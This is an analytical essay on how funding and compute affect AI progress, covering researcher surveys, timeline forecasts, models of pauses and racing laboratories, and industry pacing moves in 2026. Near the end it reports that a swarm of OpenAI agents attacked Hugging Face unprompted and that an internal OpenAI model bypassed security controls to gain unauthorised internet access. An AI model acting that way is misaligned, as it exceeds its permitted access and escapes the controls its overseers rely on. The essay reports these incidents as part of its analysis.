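In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project that polls AI researchers, asked some of them how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. The inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computation, work on larger and more available training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Their answers are the most direct survey evidence on how much funding has mattered to AI progress.

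### A decade with half the resources

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in the past year at one of six leading venues, though most questions went to only some of them. Participants thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much. They gave the smallest effects to researcher effort and algorithms, with funding and data in between. But they thought all five factors had contributed substantially, and Grace and colleagues took the fairly even spread as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

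The wording may have helped to put computing first, because anyone who thought of halving the fall in price in dollar terms was removing most of the improvement. Suppose that the price of a unit of computing fell from $100 to $10 over the decade. Half of that fall in dollars would leave the price at $55, so a dollar would buy 1.8 times as much as at the start, instead of ten times. Half in proportional terms would leave the price at about $32, and a dollar would buy 3.2 times as much.

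Funding is even harder to isolate, because it pays for researchers, data and chips. Participants had to decide for themselves whether halving funding would also halve those. Many more participants answered 0% or 100% than Grace and colleagues expected, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

An answer of 30% for funding, for example, implies that ten years of progress would have taken about 14 years with half the money (10/0.7). That would be a large effect, but no single entrant supplied half of the field's money. The answers also don't show what doubling the money would have achieved.

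AI Impacts had used nearly the same questionnaire in 2016 and 2022, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It is unclear whether AI Impacts repeated the question about inputs in its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey only as covering the pace of progress and the nature and effects of advanced AI.

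*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an older survey, asked about the opposite case, unlimited computation, and 51.2% of participants thought it would at least double the rate of progress. Nearly half therefore expected less than a doubling, even with more computation than any entrant could buy. Participants also gave a better than 75% chance that training compute would keep growing for another decade at the rate OpenAI had measured in 2018, roughly tenfold a year. It has since grown about fivefold a year, so they were too optimistic about compute growth, though they may have been right about its effect on progress.

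### Researchers' dates before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts has also asked researchers since 2016 when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2061, and those in 2022 gave the same chance by 2060. The capital spending of the four largest technology companies grew about sixfold between 2015 and 2022, with little effect on the forecast.

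The expected date then moved to 2047 in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched that year, and researchers seem to have reacted to what the models could do rather than to anyone's budget. Spending contributed indirectly, since GPT-4 required a much larger training run than GPT-3. But a change in the expected date doesn't mean the actual timeline changed. If large models were always going to be this capable, ChatGPT may mainly have corrected a mistaken forecast.

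The December 2024 survey put the date at 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts had emailed 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Its researchers think the sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws from. The sample is therefore most likely to be missing the people who know most about what additional chips achieve.

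Survey answers depend so much on wording that they can't reveal a shift of a few months or even a few years. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the 50% date for full automation was 2042 when the question asked about every task and 2098 when it asked about every occupation. In 2023, participants who estimated the probability for given years put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who named a year for given probabilities put it 17 years away. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years, but forecasts for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

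Another reason not to look for an entrant's effect here is that the questions about specific tasks count a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. If a company finally decided to use an overhang, people would get the system sooner, but the answer to these questions would not change.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

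Spending on AI rose steeply throughout 2025, yet many forecasters moved their dates later. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, attributed this to growing awareness of how uneven AI's performance is and to the "enormous inertia" of the real world. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) relays his remarks from The Guardian.

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before then.

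Users of the forecasting site Metaculus also moved their date for "weakly general AI" later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028. The definition requires one system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well at school mathematics and a test of common-sense reading, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. A forecaster might reasonably move this date later just because no company seems interested in building one system that does all four. The date for the site's more demanding "first general AI system" was October 2032 as of July 2026.

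The Forecasting Research Institute has a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). It defines AGI more strictly still, as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026 the median panellist saw an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

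The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns about these late dates. It surveyed the panel in November and December 2025 about AI that helps to develop AI, and in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* it judges from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. The table gives its members' medians for the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

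| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The ranges around these medians are very wide. In August, Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for April's revision, none of which is spending on compute. METR had updated its time horizon measure, new models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024, and Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months rather than every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80%-reliability time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the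 horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, as much as a training run ten times larger would on the lowest estimate from the forecasting models.

In the group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue as a way to estimate how close AI is to automating coding. They prefer a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

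An entrant could affect this calculation by shortening the doubling time. If it fell from five months to four, the date would be January 2028. The group's full model includes compute, and anyone can change its inputs on the project's website. But the published medians assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so the forecasters have not given separate dates for a race with fewer companies.

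### The November revision

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who forecasts the earliest dates in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

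Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days before. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. The group had therefore moved its dates later in December 2025 and earlier in November 2026 largely because of its estimates of the speedup from AI, which it had badly misjudged in between.

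METR also said it was "confident" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is the strongest evidence that the autumn's earlier dates did not come from a new burst of spending on training. But it concerns only a change in the growth rate; training compute was still growing, and the AI systems that help Anthropic's researchers also need many chips. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding.

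Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling. Some of their methods use Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity, which may be too high. But even assuming no further acceleration, one of their simple calculations gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty about its inputs.

### If money runs out, or scale is the wrong method

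Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He has argued that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently, because a model may have to generate a long answer before it gets any feedback on whether the answer was right. Multiplying the computation used for reinforcement learning also becomes expensive once it is no longer a small part of a laboratory's budget.

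A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also worried about limits on compute. The forecaster's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates METR's trend to month-long tasks at 80% reliability and gets a date four years away. The forecaster doubts that the trend can be extended so far, partly because growth in compute will probably start to slow near the end of that period. The forecast also allows for automated research to speed up progress at about the same time, and METR's findings suggest that this speedup has come before the slowdown in compute.

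Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, however large they become. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of the 103 researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Another 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were.

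People who think a breakthrough is needed don't necessarily expect a long wait. In the same poll, 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% of participants must have held both views. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, perhaps from the laboratories that spend the most, as happened with reasoning models. The percentages are rough, though, because the poll had only 103 participants.

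If LeCun is right, further spending on language models could leave the date of human-level AI unchanged, or could delay it by drawing people away from better ideas. Suppose an alternative method would take ten years to develop if every researcher who preferred it worked on it, but scale-first companies hire away a fifth of them with high salaries. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the work would then take 12.5 years.

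Some of the spending would still help. Most AI chips can train other kinds of model, and language models that write code can assist researchers working on other approaches. Because transformative AI doesn't have to match people at everything, scaling could bring it nearer even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence.

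## What earlier arrival would mean for safety work

In most of the forecasting models, a tenfold larger training run brings transformative AI forward by between six months and a little over a year. People preparing for it would lose about that much time, and some kinds of preparation would suffer more than others.

### Work that needs time and work that needs advanced models

A legislature takes about as long to pass a law whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. Suppose a government needs 24 months to write a law, pass it and staff an agency to enforce it, and a dangerous system is 30 months away. The agency then has six months to work before the system arrives. If new spending makes the system arrive six months sooner, the agency has no time to work before then. Universities have a similar problem, because a new doctoral student takes years to become an experienced safety researcher.

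Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Technical research on AI safety depends less on time alone, because researchers also need suitable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models far more informative, and thinks that "an extra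 year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei isn't a neutral judge, since a pause in 2023 would have stopped his own company's work. His argument also applies only to technical research, because lawmakers and universities could have used a pause just as well in 2023 as they could now.

The period that matters for technical researchers runs from the first models worth studying to the first dangerous ones. If training compute has to grow 100-fold in that period and grows fourfold a year, the period lasts 3.3 years. If an entrant makes the largest training run ten times bigger before the period begins, the period starts and ends earlier but is just as long. The same jump during the period would shorten it by 20 months, or half. Fivefold annual growth throughout the period, instead of fourfold, would shorten it by five or six months.

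If Amodei is right that the useful period for technical safety research has begun, speeding up AI through spending did little harm to that research in 2021 but takes away its most valuable time in 2026.

### The overhang argument for scaling early

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual passage from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. He thought shorter timelines would make coordination easier and would probably slow the takeoff by leaving less of a compute overhang.

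The reasoning is that chips improve whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If developers hold back for years and one of them then spends freely, capability could rise in months as much as it otherwise would have over years, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from the models in between. Developers who use better chips as they become available would avoid that jump.

This works only if the supply of chips doesn't depend much on AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, so a developer who waited two years could buy 2.2 times as much computation with the same money. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, or more than sixfold over two years. Most of that growth comes from larger budgets, and OpenAI did a great deal to encourage them by launching ChatGPT. Early scaling therefore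 used up one overhang but helped create a much larger stock of chips, which a government could pool for a single project.

Steady scaling also did not prevent a new method from causing a jump in capabilities. Reasoning models raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by nearly five points in September 2024, after years of rapid growth in compute.

Past overhangs have not always closed suddenly. Jones pointed out that in 2020 Google could afford a much larger model than GPT-3, but the company took more than three years to train one 100 times as large. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no good examples. This is some evidence against a sudden jump after a pause, but few technologies depend as heavily as AI does on one input that keeps accumulating while developers wait.

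The overhang argument is strongest as an objection to a pause that stops training but lets companies keep buying chips. It is a poor reason for a new entrant to spend more, because its purchases would add to the stock of chips that makes a later jump in capabilities possible.

### Starting late with more chips

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how a laboratory could use the growth of compute during a delay to make AI safer. The model covers the same final stretch as Gan's model of racing laboratories. That stretch takes 18 months at full speed, with half of a laboratory's compute going to capability research and 5% to safety.

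A laboratory that starts τ months late can follow the same path with a smaller share of its compute:

x₀ · e^(−Gτ) · K(τ + u) = x₀ · K(u)

In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. A laboratory that starts 12 months late therefore needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research, instead of the usual half. It reaches every milestone a year late, but has an extra 37.5% of its compute to use for safety or customers.

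The monthly danger of a catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

F is capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The function h gives the danger of operating a model for a month, and k gives the danger of moving to a more capable one. Going slower adds months of operation but gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Each increase of ln 2 in S halves the danger.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the danger below a ceiling and to limit the delay. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, close to the 1% that the AI Futures Project gave as an example. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about that long to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The whole period can therefore last at most 30 months.

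Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the laboratory uses all of its compute for safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes more than 34 months, and the laboratory can't keep both promises under any policy. Keeping both requires productivity of at least 57% of his assumed value, and at exactly 57% the laboratory would have no compute left to build the AI.

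He also found a policy that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The laboratory spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then uses an eighth of its compute to follow the original development path and the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for development at full speed in his main scenario. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with 7.5 months of preparation is enough, and customers lose 4.1% rather than 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

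Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan inferred a rate from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treated this cut as the result of a 12-month pause, which implies that each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger.

The same figure can be used to roughly estimate how much an early arrival would raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the risk would have been 25%, and an entrant eliminates six months of ordinary safety research before the final stretch. If that research would have been as productive as research during the stretch, losing it raises the risk to 38%. If it would have been half as productive, the risk rises to 31%, and if safety research achieves nothing, the risk stays at 25%. Earlier arrival therefore adds the most risk through lost research time if safety research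 works well.

Gan's main scenario assumes that knowledge gained from earlier models keeps its full value for later ones. Amodei's comparison with bacteria gives reason to doubt this, and Gan acknowledges that his bounds become less precise if the knowledge loses value. Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the laboratory does. A real company that turned away all its customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for more chips. If its compute did not grow, a late start would not reduce the share of compute it needs for capability research.

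### How long a leader can wait

The year of delay in Gan's scenario depends on how quickly foreign competitors could catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. Chinese companies train models on the output of American models, copy methods that have already worked and read about promising techniques, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

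ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American laboratories' compute or their use of AI in research would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer would reduce the lead even less. But it would not slow capability growth inside the laboratories, so it would leave more time to test each model but little extra time before the next one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) has a similar starting point, with a follower six months behind the leader. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. But if the follower keeps racing, capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the combined chance, because the leader slows down most near the end and the follower catches up when the models are most dangerous.

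An agreement between the two countries avoids this, but compute keeps growing while they pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months two years later. Once it takes less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of the countries.

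Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling that cost makes it unworkable from the start. If each country commits to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause, from 2035 to 2040.

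The model also suggests that building data centres now could make it harder to slow down later. In the model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. The government of a country that is behind could therefore shorten the time available for safety work by paying for a large national project, even if the project's models never reach the frontier.

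### Should safety-minded laboratories join the frontier?

Anthropic's founders wanted to make AI safer by building it themselves. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company hoped to develop safety methods others would adopt and to pressure competitors by attracting the best researchers. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

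Recruitment is his main example. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But he admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

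Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth encouraging the race. Amodei also concedes that a company can influence others to some extent without leading, which weakens the case for being first. Mowshowitz is wary of the recruitment evidence too, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values.

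There is some evidence for both sides. Judging by release dates alone, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought one step in frontier capability forward by 12 weeks. Anthropic's demand for chips also gives suppliers a reason to expand.

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Later that month, the White House recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic's example may have influenced that recommendation, though the government was also responding to security incidents that summer.

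If Anthropic brought dangerous AI forward by 12 weeks, it would need to reduce the later danger by about 21% to make up for the lost safety research, assuming that research is as productive as Gan supposes. If it is half as productive, a reduction of about 11% would be enough. Nobody can measure the lost research or the reduction in danger well, and Anthropic's effect on its competitors' plans could make the lost time longer.

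### What rivalry has done to safety practice

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a contest to reach AGI first could become a race to the bottom on safety. They focus mainly on the United States and China, but companies have already changed their safety practices in ways that fit this pattern.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests and other improvements had sped up the work. Competition probably contributed to the shorter testing periods, but shorter testing is not necessarily worse. The report also relied heavily on anonymous sources.

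The companies' written policies are clearer evidence because they mention competitors directly. The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor and Transformer reported. Anthropic weakened this standard because other companies would not stop, even though it had started building frontier models partly to improve industry standards.

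Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, although its policy no longer required a delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). But competitors can't rely on a voluntary decision as they could on a binding promise, so it is less useful as a basis for industry-wide restraint.

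### The turn to pacing in 2026

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier capability growth to give safety work more time. By August 2026 the industry already seemed to be doing something like this, though the companies had no formal agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them. Employees of frontier laboratories took up the idea of pacing in an open letter.

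Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September. He thought AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

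He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies and their AI companies agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic could admit outside evaluators on its own. It is legally difficult for companies to coordinate on speed, and they would need government support to do it.

OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models the same month. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model had bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI was therefore responding to a specific failure, while Amodei said Anthropic's later delay was a precaution.

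The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it and promised safety controls and audits, but it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In his paper on racing laboratories, Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because each company gains as much as before from going faster. In his model, even requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its compute on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on research would lower it to 4.1% but stretch development from 18 months to 69.

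Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic may delay training further if its security and alignment are not good enough by January.

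Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks of progress. Its smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company may also have more chips by January. If its compute doubles every six months, it will have about 17% more than in mid-November, so a three-month training run could finish nearly two weeks sooner.

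Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Two weeks is much shorter than the nine-month lag in the AI Futures Project's example. In Gan's scenario, researchers would have to use models 21 months old to delay development by a year.

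Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, though these limits could rise as safety methods improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

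Perplexity is closely related to the loss in the scaling laws, so a limit based on it could restrain very large pre-training runs. The limit would be less effective against the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would also use other tests, and the overall effect would depend heavily on them.

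Neither company stopped releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes. Amodei wants legislation because voluntary measures won't bind everyone, but the new Congress doesn't take office until January 2027. Even a bill that passed quickly would probably come too late to affect models companies train that winter.

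Spending plans have hardly changed. Weeks after Amodei's first essay and OpenAI's pause, Amazon and Alphabet forecast higher spending for 2027. Microsoft's cut for 2026 was due to late suppliers, not pacing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay. The companies have slowed some training while the chip supply keeps growing, so they could make up much of the lost time if they raced again.
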